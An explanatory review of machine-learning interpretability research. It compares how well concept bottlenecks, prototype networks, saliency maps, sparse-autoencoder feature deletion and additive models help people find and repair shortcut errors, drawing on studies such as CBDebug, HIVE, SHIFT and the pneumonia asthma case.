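Enouen and Galhotra (ICLR 2026) did run that test. In their method, CBDebug, a person first marks the concepts or prototypes to remove. The method then uses those choices to change the training data in three steps.

In the labelling step, the model scores every training image on the removed concepts. If a user has removed "bamboo" and "forest", each image gets a score for both, and these scores substitute for the missing background labels.

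The reweighting step makes a second copy of the data in which the bird labels are in random order, so that the background scores no longer predict them. A small classifier, η, learns to estimate the probability that a given pair of label *y* and scores *v* comes from the shuffled copy. Each training image then gets the weight

*u*ᵢ = η(*y*ᵢ, *v*ᵢ) / (1 − η(*y*ᵢ, *v*ᵢ))

A waterbird with a high bamboo score is rare in the real data and more common in the shuffled copy. If η gives it a probability of 0.9, its weight is 0.9/0.1 = 9. A waterbird on a lake might get a probability of 0.3, so its weight would be 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43.

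Enouen and Galhotra report the average weights from one user's choices on Waterbirds. The table's last column shows what the formula would give if the concept scores recorded the background perfectly. Those values follow from the group sizes.

| Group | Training images | Average weight | Weight with perfect background scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
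| Waterbird on land | 56 | 7.1 | 14.7 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The weights remove only about half of the association between background and bird type. In the original data, landbirds make up 98% of the images with land backgrounds and 15% of those with water backgrounds. With the average weights, these shares become about 91% and 46%. Both would have to be 77%, the overall share of landbirds, for the background to be uninformative.

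The augmentation step works on the images that fit the shortcut. The lower an image's weight, the more likely CBDebug is to add a removed concept to it, without changing the label. For example, it might add a patch of bamboo to a photograph of a waterbird on water. For prototype networks, CBDebug pastes in patches from the training images, and for text-based concepts, it blends the photograph with a generated picture of the concept. It then retrains the model on the altered and reweighted images.

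### What the six students achieved

In the main experiment, six computer science graduate students each reviewed two kinds of model, the prototype network PIP-Net and a post hoc concept bottleneck built on the image-text model CLIP. They reviewed both on Waterbirds and on a version of MetaShift in which the task is to tell cats from dogs and the shortcut is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. Enouen and Galhotra had trained three copies of each model, so two students reviewed each copy.

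The instructions warned the students about shortcuts, with the example of a wolf classifier that relies on snow. They also said that the post hoc model's concept list included some deliberately suspicious candidates. The experiment therefore tests whether people can pick out bad concepts when they know some are present, but not whether they would have noticed the fault without being warned.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations. JTT and LfF are repair methods that use no human feedback.

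| Method | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.9 ± 2.7 | 52.4 ± 2.0 | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 84.5 ± 2.2 |
| Removal | 74.4 ± 2.2 | 55.0 ± 2.6 | 13.9 ± 15.8 | 73.9 ± 15.0 |
| Removal, then ordinary retraining | 72.5 ± 1.0 | 53.3 ± 2.1 | 33.2 ± 6.4 | 84.4 ± 2.7 |
| ProtoPDebug | 71.6 ± 1.9 | 52.4 ± 1.4 | – | – |
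| Reweighting only | 74.2 ± 4.8 | 56.1 ± 1.3 | 55.6 ± 15.2 | 87.3 ± 1.8 |
| Augmentation only | 75.5 ± 2.9 | 55.6 ± 3.3 | 25.9 ± 11.4 | 86.3 ± 4.5 |
| CBDebug | 79.4 ± 4.3 | 57.3 ± 3.1 | 51.9 ± 16.2 | 89.3 ± 1.3 |
| JTT | 71.7 ± 2.6 | 51.9 ± 1.6 | – | – |
| LfF | 75.4 ± 0.8 | 56.0 ± 1.4 | – | – |

CBDebug beat simple removal in all four cases. ProtoPDebug made almost no difference to PIP-Net. Enouen and Galhotra could not use ProtoPDebug on the post hoc model because its loss acts on a layer they kept frozen. The post hoc model's results vary so much on Waterbirds that the difference between full CBDebug and reweighting alone means little. Even after the repair, that model classified only about half of its worst group correctly.

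### Why removal can make a model worse

Deleting faulty concepts slightly helped PIP-Net but cut the post hoc model's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by nearly half. Enouen and Galhotra think the difference comes from the number of concepts. PIP-Net uses 100 to 200, so it can still use others after the deletion. The post hoc model uses only 10 to 30, and had learned to rely on a few strong background concepts more than on the birds themselves.

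Suppose such a model predicts "waterbird" whenever 2 × "lake" + 0.8 × "webbed feet" − 1 is above zero. A duck on a lake scores 1.8 and a duck on land scores −0.2, so the model gets the first right and the second wrong. After a user deletes "lake", both ducks score −0.2 and the model gets both wrong. The user correctly identified the shortcut, but the weight on "webbed feet" and the constant −1 were learned alongside "lake", and deleting "lake" doesn't retrain them.

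Retraining fixes the adjustment, but the training images still have the old correlation, so the model can come to rely on a different concept that carries it. When Enouen and Galhotra retrained the post hoc model in the ordinary way, "water" appeared among its top concepts for waterbirds and "bamboo" among those for landbirds. On MetaShift, the original model associated cats with "bookcase", and the retrained one associated them with "bedroom". *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) removes a concept with less computation by estimating the model that full retraining without it would have produced. But if the data still contain the correlation, even a perfect estimate would have the same weakness.

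CBDebug did better here. The repaired model's top five concepts for each type of bird were all features of birds, such as "duck-like body" and "olive crown". The lists for other datasets are less reassuring. CelebA contains photographs of faces, and the task is to tell blonde hair from dark hair without using gender as a shortcut. After CBDebug, "male face" was no longer among the top concepts for dark hair, but the new top five included "granite", "mirror" and "house". A user who wanted a model that relies on hair would need another round of debugging.

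### How much the human feedback contributes

The two students who reviewed the same copy agreed far more about PIP-Net (on average, 97.9% on Waterbirds and 82.4% on MetaShift) than about the post hoc model (51.4% and 44.8%). It is probably easier to see that an image patch misses the bird than to decide whether a phrase like "green primary color" refers to feathers or leaves. The students' disagreement may explain some of the variation in the post hoc results, because the untouched copies differed much less from one another.

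Enouen and Galhotra also replaced the students with GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI language model, which judged each text concept from a short prompt. CBDebug then raised the post hoc model's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 58.3%, slightly above the 51.9% reached with the students' feedback. Removal alone left accuracy at 2.5%. Given the spreads in these results, this is weak evidence about the value of human judgement, and it doesn't show that people were needed.

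The automated feedback made it easy to add two more datasets. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. On ISIC, a set of skin-lesion images with shortcuts such as rulers and ink marks, the AUROC rose from 39.3 to 58.0, where guessing would score 50. That is a large improvement, but the classifier is still too weak for clinical use.

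The comparison with methods that use no feedback is also closer than the headline results suggest. JTT ("Just Train Twice") trains a model, then trains again with extra weight on the images it got wrong. LfF ("Learning from Failure") trains a deliberately biased model and gives extra weight to the images on which that model does poorly. JTT did not improve PIP-Net, but LfF beat the students' deletions on both datasets. CBDebug finished 4.0 points ahead of LfF on Waterbirds and 1.3 points ahead on MetaShift, where the spread was 3.1.

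Both methods were designed for ordinary networks, but Enouen and Galhotra ran them only on PIP-Net. Their results therefore compare ways of repairing a transparent model. They didn't test a dense network, so a developer can't use the results to judge whether choosing a transparent model made the repair easier.

### Repairing a dense network's last layer

Dense networks also have a simple repair, which is to retrain only the last layer. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that networks trained on Waterbirds learn about the birds as well as the backgrounds. When the task was reversed and networks had to predict the background, they used the bird as a shortcut. A faulty classifier may therefore already contain the features it needs but weigh them badly. The repair keeps the other layers fixed and refits the last one on images in which the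 background no longer predicts the bird.

*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) reports that last-layer retraining raised a dense network's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 72.9% to 92.6%. CBDebug raised PIP-Net's from 71.9% to 79.4%. These results don't show that the dense network was easier to repair, because the two methods had different information. Last-layer retraining needs images labelled by background, and a developer who has those labels has already found the fault. CBDebug had to estimate the backgrounds from the concepts that the students removed. The 13-point gap could be due entirely to the labels, or partly to the different networks.

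The comparison is still useful because last-layer retraining and the repair of a post hoc bottleneck both freeze a network and refit a linear layer on top. The main difference is that the bottleneck's layer takes named concepts as its inputs. An obvious experiment would be to refit the last layer of a dense network using the weights that CBDebug derives from a user's choices. If the dense network did as well as the repaired bottleneck, the concept list would help people find the fault but would be unnecessary in the deployed model. Enouen and Galhotra say that their approach could extend to post hoc explanations of ordinary networks, with neurons serving as concepts, but they did not test this.

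Last-layer retraining raised accuracy for malignant skin lesions without a patch on the skin from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy fell significantly for benign lesions without a patch and slightly overall. These figures can't be compared with CBDebug's ISIC results, which use a different measure and different data splits. Refitting one layer may not remove every unwanted feature from the model's reasoning, even when worst-group accuracy looks good, according to the 2023 paper.

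Methods that try to correct dense networks through explanations often depend on labels too. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes how to find a shortcut's direction in a network's activations, much as a post hoc bottleneck finds its concepts. Somebody first has to label which images contain the shortcut.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) presents a newer method that uses counterfactuals, which are versions of an image altered to change the model's prediction. They showed that a classifier for telling freight cars from passenger cars, built as a linear layer on the frozen vision model DINOv3, relied on rail tracks and graffiti. One round of correction for the tracks raised the average accuracy over groups from 96.4% to 97.2%, removing about a fifth of the remaining errors.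 The paper contrasts this approach with methods based on metadata, so the correction seems to rely on judging the altered images, with track labels needed to measure the result. These averages, from a classifier that was already very accurate, can't be compared with worst-group results on Waterbirds.

### Deleting features from a dense language model

The closest thing to a direct comparison is in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), which compares a method called SHIFT with a concept bottleneck on the same text classification task. In SHIFT, a person deletes features from a classifier built on a dense language model.

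The task was to tell professors from nurses in short biographies. The classifier was a linear layer on the activations of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. Its training data included only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

SHIFT begins by splitting the model's activations into features with sparse autoencoders. It then estimates how much each feature matters to the classifier, using the quantity

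IE = *m*(*x* | feature set to 0) − *m*(*x*)

where *m* is the classifier's loss on biography *x*. A large positive value means that the classifier does worse without the feature. Calculating this exactly would mean rerunning the model for every feature, so Marks and colleagues approximate it from gradients.

This left 67 features. For each one, the researchers looked at the texts that activated it most strongly and the words whose probabilities it changed. They judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, including some that promote female-associated language, and set all 55 to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the original, biased data. They used no gender labels in the repair.

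The bottleneck baseline, concept bottleneck probing, measures the similarity between the language model's representation of a biography and each concept vector in a set. A probe then predicts the profession from those similarities alone. The table shows the results on the balanced test set, where the predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match gender 50% of the time.

| Method | Profession accuracy | Match with gender | Worst-group accuracy |
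|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Deleting 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Deleting 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

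On this evidence, a dense model with the right post hoc tool was easier to repair than a concept bottleneck. The two approaches shared a language model, a training set and a test, so the comparison is much closer to fair than any on Waterbirds. Deletion alone produced most of the improvement. Retraining on biased data then helped further, whereas in the post hoc bottleneck for birds it had brought the shortcut back.

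But the comparison put the bottleneck at a disadvantage. Marks and colleagues adapted it from a method for images and text, and it works on top of a frozen dense model, so its architecture didn't affect what that model learned. More importantly, they describe a person inspecting and deleting features only for SHIFT. Volunteers in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' study improved a bottleneck by about ten points when they could delete concepts, and similar deletions might have narrowed the gap here. The researchers who judged SHIFT's features had also planted the fault, so they already knew that gender was the problem. They argue that SHIFT doesn't require anyone to know the shortcut in advance, which is plausible, but this experiment can't confirm it.

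The result also depends on the sparse autoencoders. When Marks and colleagues tried to apply SHIFT to individual neurons, they could interpret almost none of them and gave up. Even deleting the neurons most responsible for predicting gender left worst-group accuracy at 41.5%. The autoencoders take a lot of compute to train, and they failed to capture between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations, so that part remains unreadable. Someone who chooses a dense model for its ease of repair therefore has to train autoencoders for it or find a model that already has them.

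Later work has extended SHIFT but has not settled whether the concept bottleneck would match it given equal effort. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tested a new method, CircuitLasso, on the biographies against baselines including SHIFT and concept bottleneck probing. It reports that CircuitLasso needs fewer features and much less computing time than SHIFT, particularly on large models. Its analysts knew what the fault was and searched specifically for features correlated with gender.

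*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) moved the experiment to Gemma-2-2B, a model roughly 30 times larger than Pythia-70M, and replaced the human judge with a language model. The method first selected the 50 features most closely tied to the unwanted signal, and the language model then removed any it could not interpret. Scores before and after this filter were highly correlated (*r* = 0.81). Most of the selected features passed the filter, so the choice of features depended mainly on the first step, which used knowledge of the unwanted signal.

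## Do people spot errors better with prototypes than with saliency maps?

In most of these repair experiments, the researchers already knew what was wrong with the model. A developer usually has to notice the fault first, and the explanation she sees affects her chances. A saliency map shows which part of the photograph mattered, while a prototype network also shows training images that it treats as similar to that part, which ought to make a bad prediction easier to recognise. The HIVE study by Kim and colleagues tested both kinds of explanation on the same tasks. Prototypes did better on one task and saliency maps on another, but neither result is good evidence about finding bugs.

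### What each model shows its user

ProtoPNet turns a photograph into a grid of vectors, each describing one region. It compares every region with every prototype and keeps the highest similarity score for each prototype. Each species' score is a weighted sum of these similarities.

A wrong prediction can look convincing because every prototype has a best match somewhere in the photograph, including the prototypes of the wrong species. Suppose species A has prototypes of a red cap and a barred wing, species B has prototypes of a red cap and a plain wing, and all the weights are 1. In a photograph of species B with its wing in shadow, the similarities are 3.0 and 2.2 for A, and 2.9 and 2.0 for B, so the model picks A by 5.2 to 4.9. The user sees a red cap matched with a red cap and a wing matched with a wing, and has little reason to suspect an error.

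ProtoTree places a prototype at each decision node of a tree. At each node, the model takes one branch if some region of the photograph is similar enough to the prototype and the other if not, until it reaches a leaf, which gives the species. The absence of a feature, such as a red cap, can therefore count as evidence. The tree for the CUB bird photographs has 511 decision nodes, and the explanation of one prediction follows up to ten of them.

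GradCAM is a post hoc tool for ordinary networks. It measures how strongly a class score depends on each feature map in a late layer, then combines the maps into a heatmap over the photograph. In a photograph of a bird, for example, a user can see that the wing mattered, but not whether its colour, shape or pattern did.

Kim and colleagues also included BagNet, an interpretable-by-design model that produces heatmaps. It scores small regions of the image separately for each class, adds up the scores and picks the class with the highest total. Including BagNet lets readers see whether a result depends on the type of model or on the format of the explanation.

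### Judging one prediction at a time

Kim and colleagues ran 19 studies, each with 50 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Most participants knew little about machine learning. The researchers hid the species names so that people had to rely on the explanations instead of their knowledge of birds.

In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. The table shows how often they leaned towards accepting the prediction.

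| Explanation | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |
| GradCAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 15.6 |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.6 |

The 60% figure for convincing explanations of wrong predictions is roughly the average of the third column. ProtoPNet had the lowest rate in that column, but its users still accepted more than half of the model's mistakes.

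In their tables, Kim and colleagues test each method against chance, not against the other methods. A *t*-test on their published means and standard deviations gives *p* ≈ 0.03 for the difference between ProtoPNet and GradCAM on wrong bird predictions. This difference is no longer significant after correcting for the six possible comparisons among the four methods. ProtoTree and GradCAM don't differ clearly even without a correction (*p* ≈ 0.46).

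Prototypes also weren't consistently better than heatmaps. On birds, BagNet's heatmaps did about as well as ProtoPNet's prototypes, and ProtoTree's prototypes did about as badly as GradCAM's heatmaps. GradCAM did worse than BagNet on birds but better on ImageNet. Because these differences are so unstable, ProtoPNet's lead on one dataset isn't a good reason to choose a prototype network.

### Choosing among four predictions

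In Kim and colleagues' main test, the distinction task, participants saw four predictions, each with an explanation, and chose the one they thought was correct. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table shows how often participants chose correctly for the bird photographs.

| | GradCAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction was right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
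| Model's prediction was wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | – | – |

When the model was right, GradCAM users scored 16.7 points higher than ProtoPNet users (*p* ≈ 0.01, or about 0.06 after correcting for six comparisons). Their lead over ProtoTree users was much larger and holds up under any reasonable correction. But Kim and colleagues give no results for either prototype model when the prediction was wrong, so their main task can't show whether prototypes or saliency maps are better for catching errors.

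A second question, asked only about GradCAM and BagNet, helps explain GradCAM's high score. Participants had to pick the class they thought the model had predicted. GradCAM users got this right 69.2% of the time when the model's prediction was correct and 53.6% when it was wrong. But when it was wrong, they found the true class only 26.4% of the time, about as often as by guessing. The heatmaps seem to have helped people recognise the class the model had predicted, which is the true class only when the model is right. That doesn't help someone find out whether the model has made a mistake.

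The overall figure of about 40% on this task combines results ranging from 26% to 71%. It supports the conclusion that these explanations are unreliable, but it isn't an estimate of how often people catch errors.

### Did every method get a fair test?

The participants' task differed slightly between methods. A full ProtoPNet explanation contains ten prototypes with their source images, heatmaps, similarity scores and weights. After pilot tests, Kim and colleagues left out most of these details and showed mainly the matches between prototypes and regions. This made the explanations easier to follow, but participants couldn't see how much each match counted or how narrowly one species had outscored another.

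The change to ProtoTree was larger. Participants saw the model's decisions up to the last two nodes, then judged whether each of the two remaining prototypes was present, and their answers led to one of four species. ProtoTree users therefore did part of the model's matching, while GradCAM users compared four finished explanations. The score of 33.8% suggests that people match patches differently from the model, but it doesn't measure how well they would judge a complete ProtoTree explanation.

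Kim and colleagues checked whether the decision tree format had confused participants. Participants were 86.5% accurate on a simple example, so most understood the format. They also did a version of the agreement task that is closer to debugging, in which they picked the first step of the tree that they disagreed with. Their accuracy was 52.8%, not significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

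Reading prototypes also took longer. The average session lasted 13.6 minutes for ProtoPNet, 10.4 for ProtoTree and 6.9 for GradCAM, although part of the extra time for ProtoPNet went on rating the similarity of each match. In the same amount of time, GradCAM users could have looked at more cases. The explanations also came from different models, which make different mistakes, some easier to recognise than others.

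### What the critics of HIVE get right

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, argue that HIVE is a flawed test of prototype networks. Their best objection is that HIVE displayed prototypes using ProtoPNet's rectangles, which can cover much more than the area that activates each prototype. If a prototype responds to a branch beside a bird, a rectangle that includes the bird could hide this fault from users.

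They also object that HIVE hid the activation values, which ProtoPNet uses to reach its decision. In their own experiment, they showed participants the ten most active prototypes, with a relative confidence value and a class number for each, and asked which class the model had chosen. They used only images for which these ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's decision. Participants answered correctly for 96.0% of ProtoPNet's decisions and 48.8% of those made by ProtoPool, in which a prototype can belong to several classes.

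This is good evidence that people can follow how ProtoPNet adds up its evidence, but not that they can spot its mistakes. If seven of the ten prototypes are labelled 43, a participant can answer "43" without looking at the pictures, and would answer just as confidently if class 43 were wrong. Davoodi and colleagues did not ask participants to spot errors and did not include saliency maps, so their study can't show that HIVE underestimated prototypes on that task.

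Their other objections are weaker. They say people give unreliable answers when asked to rate vague qualities on a fine scale. That is a problem for HIVE's similarity ratings, but in the distinction task participants chose one of four options. They also point out that participants may not have known the differences between 200 bird species. Kim and colleagues chose an unfamiliar subject on purpose, so that people would have to use the explanations, though they agree that a test with bird experts would be closer to real use.

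It is fair to criticise HIVE for testing only two prototype networks on one dataset, because prototypes vary in quality. In a study by Davoodi and colleagues, people rated 95.2% of TesNet's prototypes as good patches, compared with 65.5% of ProtoPNet's. A network with better prototypes might have done better in HIVE. But clear prototypes are not enough, since people also rated 89.6% of ProtoTree's as good, and its users scored lowest on HIVE's distinction task.

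Both studies found that people's judgements of similarity often differ from those of prototype networks. Kim and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.06 between participants' similarity ratings and ProtoTree's scores. They found no significant relationship for ProtoPNet either, but their *p*-values are consistent with a test on only ten data points, which could easily miss a moderate correlation. In the later study, which has stronger evidence, participants judged a ProtoPNet prototype and the region it matched to be similar in 40.4% of cases, and even for TesNet the figure was only 43.0%.

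Davoodi and colleagues say this happens because a photograph only has to be closer to the correct class's prototype than to those of other classes to be classified correctly. The photograph and the prototype don't have to look alike to a person. They trained TesNet on seven types of cats, dogs and similar animals, with one prototype per type. It reached about 88% accuracy even though the prototypes bore little resemblance to the regions they matched. Odd-looking matches often accompany correct predictions, so they are a poor warning sign of errors.

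### Prototypes for an ordinary network

HIVE did not test prototypes on a dense model. *EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2025) adds them after training. The channels in a network's last layer usually mix several visual features. EPIC transforms these channels with a matrix, trained so that the images that most strongly activate one channel activate the others as little as possible. It then multiplies the classifier's weights by the inverse of that matrix, which cancels the transformation and keeps the predictions the same. To explain a prediction, EPIC shows the training images that most strongly activate the channels that contributed most to it.

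Borycki and colleagues repeated HIVE's agreement task with 60 people for each dataset. On birds, participants accepted 61.1% of right predictions and 70.6% of wrong ones, so the explanations seem to have made wrong predictions slightly more convincing than right ones. On ImageNet, they accepted 63.7% of right predictions and 55.3% of wrong ones. On both datasets, they accepted wrong predictions about as often as HIVE's participants did with GradCAM. By this measure, giving an ordinary network prototypes instead of heatmaps did not help people reject its mistakes.

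The same table includes InfoDisent, which keeps a trained network but changes its classification layer to separate the features. Its users accepted 57.3% of wrong predictions on birds and 44.7% on ImageNet, which suggests that changing the model may help more than adding prototypes afterwards. But Borycki and colleagues appear to have copied the GradCAM and ProtoPNet results from HIVE, since the figures are identical. They recruited their own participants on a different platform from HIVE's, so differences between the two groups of participants could explain some of the gaps between methods.

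Their second experiment shows how much the interface matters. Participants saw explanations for two classes and had to identify which one the model had chosen. EPIC users were right 55% of the time on birds, and the paper lists 51.5% for ProtoPNet, no better than guessing. Participants in the study by Davoodi and colleagues, who also saw class numbers and confidence values, were right about 96% of ProtoPNet's decisions.

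As of October 2026, no newer study appears to have randomly assigned people to prototypes or saliency maps and counted the errors they found. *DisParQ* (2026) had 120 people match image regions to learned concepts, and *ProDG* (2026) had users rate how similar and coherent the prototypes looked. In *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), users flagged prototypes that mixed two concepts and helped split them. These tasks measure whether prototypes are clear, but not whether people notice the model's mistakes.

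Studies of other example-based explanations come closer to answering this question. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) compared retrieved example images with saliency maps, an AI prediction alone and no AI. When the AI was wrong, physicians' accuracy hardly differed between the four conditions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to detect deceptive text. Similar examples, a heatmap of important words and a random heatmap all improved their decisions. Since even the random heatmap helped, any improvement from prototypes might not be due to the information in them.

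### Finding the cause of the errors

HIVE did not test whether people can find the cause of a model's errors, such as a bird classifier's reliance on the background.

Saliency maps do badly when people don't know what fault to look for. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) reports a study in which 200 people assessed a dog-breed classifier with a saliency map, one of two other post hoc explanations or no explanation. Only a concept-based method helped people detect a planted shortcut, and only when the shortcut was visible and the researchers had warned them about it.

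In that experiment, people said whether they would recommend the model for use, which may not reveal what they had noticed. In pilot tests for *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022), people approved models even when they knew the models were biased. The researchers therefore asked participants directly which attributes a model used.

The researchers generated pictures of two made-up animals built from blocks, which differed mainly in the position of their legs. They also made colour a useful clue when the leg position was ambiguous, and gave the two animals slightly different block shapes. After training a classifier on the pictures, they changed one attribute at a time to see what it had learned. Changing the leg position reversed 41.7% of its predictions, compared with 7.1% for colour and 3.9% for block shape. Changing the background reversed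 2.6%, but in no consistent direction. They therefore knew which answers were right, which is rarely possible with photographs.

The main study recruited 240 people and kept 192 after checking their written answers. Participants judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the model. One group saw only a grid of 50 pictures, sorted into five columns by how strongly the model favoured one animal. Another saw counterfactuals, in which each picture gradually changed to shift the model's prediction. The last group saw concepts that an algorithm had found in the network, each illustrated by example images with highlighted regions. The table shows how often people were right; guessing would give 50%.

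| | All five attributes | Leg position | Colour | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted pictures | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Counterfactuals | 84.5% | 100.0% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
| Concepts | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

Overall, participants did no better with the counterfactuals than with the sorted pictures. The counterfactuals made the colour bias easier to find, but they also changed the background slightly, and some participants wrongly concluded that the background mattered. The concept group did much worse than guessing. Some people in it expected the highlighting to isolate the relevant part and were confused when it covered the whole animal.

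The concept display looks a lot like the output of a prototype network, so its failure is a reason for caution about prototypes. It is only indirect evidence, because Sixt and colleagues included neither prototypes nor saliency maps, and they designed the pictures to be hard for both. A heatmap on the animal can't separate colour from shape, because they occupy the same pixels. A single patch can't show the position of the legs relative to the spine, which depends on parts of the image that are far apart.

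Prototypes should work much better for a background such as bamboo, since one patch can show it clearly. The best format may therefore depend on the fault, and a fair test would have to include several kinds of fault. It should also include the sorted grid, a page of photographs sorted by the model's output, which needs no explanation method and works with any classifier. HIVE did not include such a grid, so ProtoPNet and GradCAM could both be worse than it for finding the cause of a fault.

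## Do glass-box tabular models help people catch errors more than SHAP does?

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example of a fault in a tabular model. In the 1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One model was a set of readable rules, including one that gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent these patients home.

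The most accurate models in that project were neural networks, and the researchers assumed these networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to fix it, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but decided against using the networks on patients because they couldn't tell what other similar faults the networks had.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on data from the same project, with 14,199 patients in total. The asthma effect appeared in one of the model's 56 plots. Other plots showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which researchers on the earlier project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that early or aggressive treatment explained these effects too, but said this needed more investigation.

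The case shows that people can find such a fault in an additive model, but not that they would have missed it with SHAP, which didn't exist until 2017. The researchers also knew to expect the asthma effect, because they had already seen it in the rules. A later account, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that the neural network had probably learned the chest pain effect too, but presents this as a belief.

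*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) is the most direct comparison of the two approaches. People read an additive model's plots more accurately than SHAP plots, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions about the model or its data.

### Reading and editing one curve

An additive model makes its predictions with the formula

*g*(E[*y*]) = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₚ(*x*ₚ)

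Each *x* is a feature, and each *f* is a curve that turns that feature's value into a score. For the pneumonia model, E[*y*] is the probability of death, and *g* converts it to log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of death to the probability of survival. β₀ is a constant. Caruana and colleagues shift each curve so that its average over the training patients is zero. Their most accurate version also has terms for pairs of features, such as age and cancer, and users can read these terms as heat maps.

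Suppose an invented pneumonia model has only two features, asthma and high fever, and β₀ is −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of about 10%. One patient in ten has asthma. The asthma "curve" has just two points, −0.9 for patients with asthma and +0.1 for everyone else. A high fever adds 1.1. A patient with both conditions has a score of

−2.2 − 0.9 + 1.1 = −2.0

and a risk of 1/(1 + *e*²), or about 12%.

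A doctor who looks at the asthma plot can see that the model treats asthma as protective. If she deletes the term, the patient's score rises to −1.1 and the risk to 25%. If she instead redraws the curve so that asthma adds 0.4 to the score, the score becomes −0.7 and the risk becomes 33%. In a hospital that admits patients with a risk above 20%, either edit would get this patient admitted.

The edit takes seconds and doesn't change the fever curve. Deleting a whole term also leaves the average score unchanged, because each curve averages zero. But other features can reflect the same treatment effect. In the real model, chronic lung disease also lowers the score, so deleting the asthma term would not remove the whole reduction for a patient with both conditions.

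Whether the asthma curve is an error depends on how people use the model, which a plot of the curve doesn't show. In a set of slides, Caruana (2022) calls the pneumonia model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before doctors use it for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to predict deaths under the care patients receive, while a doctor has to decide what care to give.

### The same patient through SHAP

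A boosted-tree model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to reduce the errors of the trees before it. A tree can split patients by fever and then by asthma, so the effect of asthma may depend on fever, and then no single curve can describe it. A feature's SHAP value is its share of a prediction. To calculate it, SHAP starts from the model's average score and adds the patient's features one at a time, recording how much the average score changes with each. It then averages each feature's changes over every possible order of adding the features.

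Suppose a boosted-tree model also gives the patient with asthma and a high fever a score of −2.0. The table shows the average scores that SHAP would use for each model if it treated the two features as independent.

| Known about the patient | Additive model | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| Asthma only | −3.1 | −2.4 |
| Fever only | −1.1 | −0.4 |
| Asthma and fever | −2.0 | −2.0 |

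In the boosted-tree model, adding asthma first changes the score by −0.2, while adding it after fever changes it by −1.6. The SHAP value for asthma is the average, −0.9. The SHAP value for fever is (1.8 + 0.4)/2 = 1.1. In the additive model, asthma changes the score by −0.9 in either order, so its SHAP value is the value on the curve.

The two models therefore have the same SHAP explanation for this patient, even though they work differently. In the boosted-tree model, asthma makes little difference on average but greatly lowers the score of patients with a fever. A doctor might take the −0.9 to mean that the patient's risk would be 25% if the model ignored asthma. That is correct for the additive model, but when only the fever is known, the boosted-tree model's average score is −0.4, a risk of 40%.

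She would still see a negative value for asthma and could become suspicious, so SHAP could have exposed the original fault. The SHAP software can also plot one feature's SHAP values for many patients. If one patient in five has a high fever, patients with asthma and fever would appear at −0.9 on this plot, and those with asthma alone would appear close to zero. An attentive analyst could tell from this spread that the effect of asthma depends on something else. An additive model without a term for asthma and fever together can't represent this dependence. Its asthma plot describes the model exactly but wouldn't show that the protective effect in the data was limited to patients with a fever.

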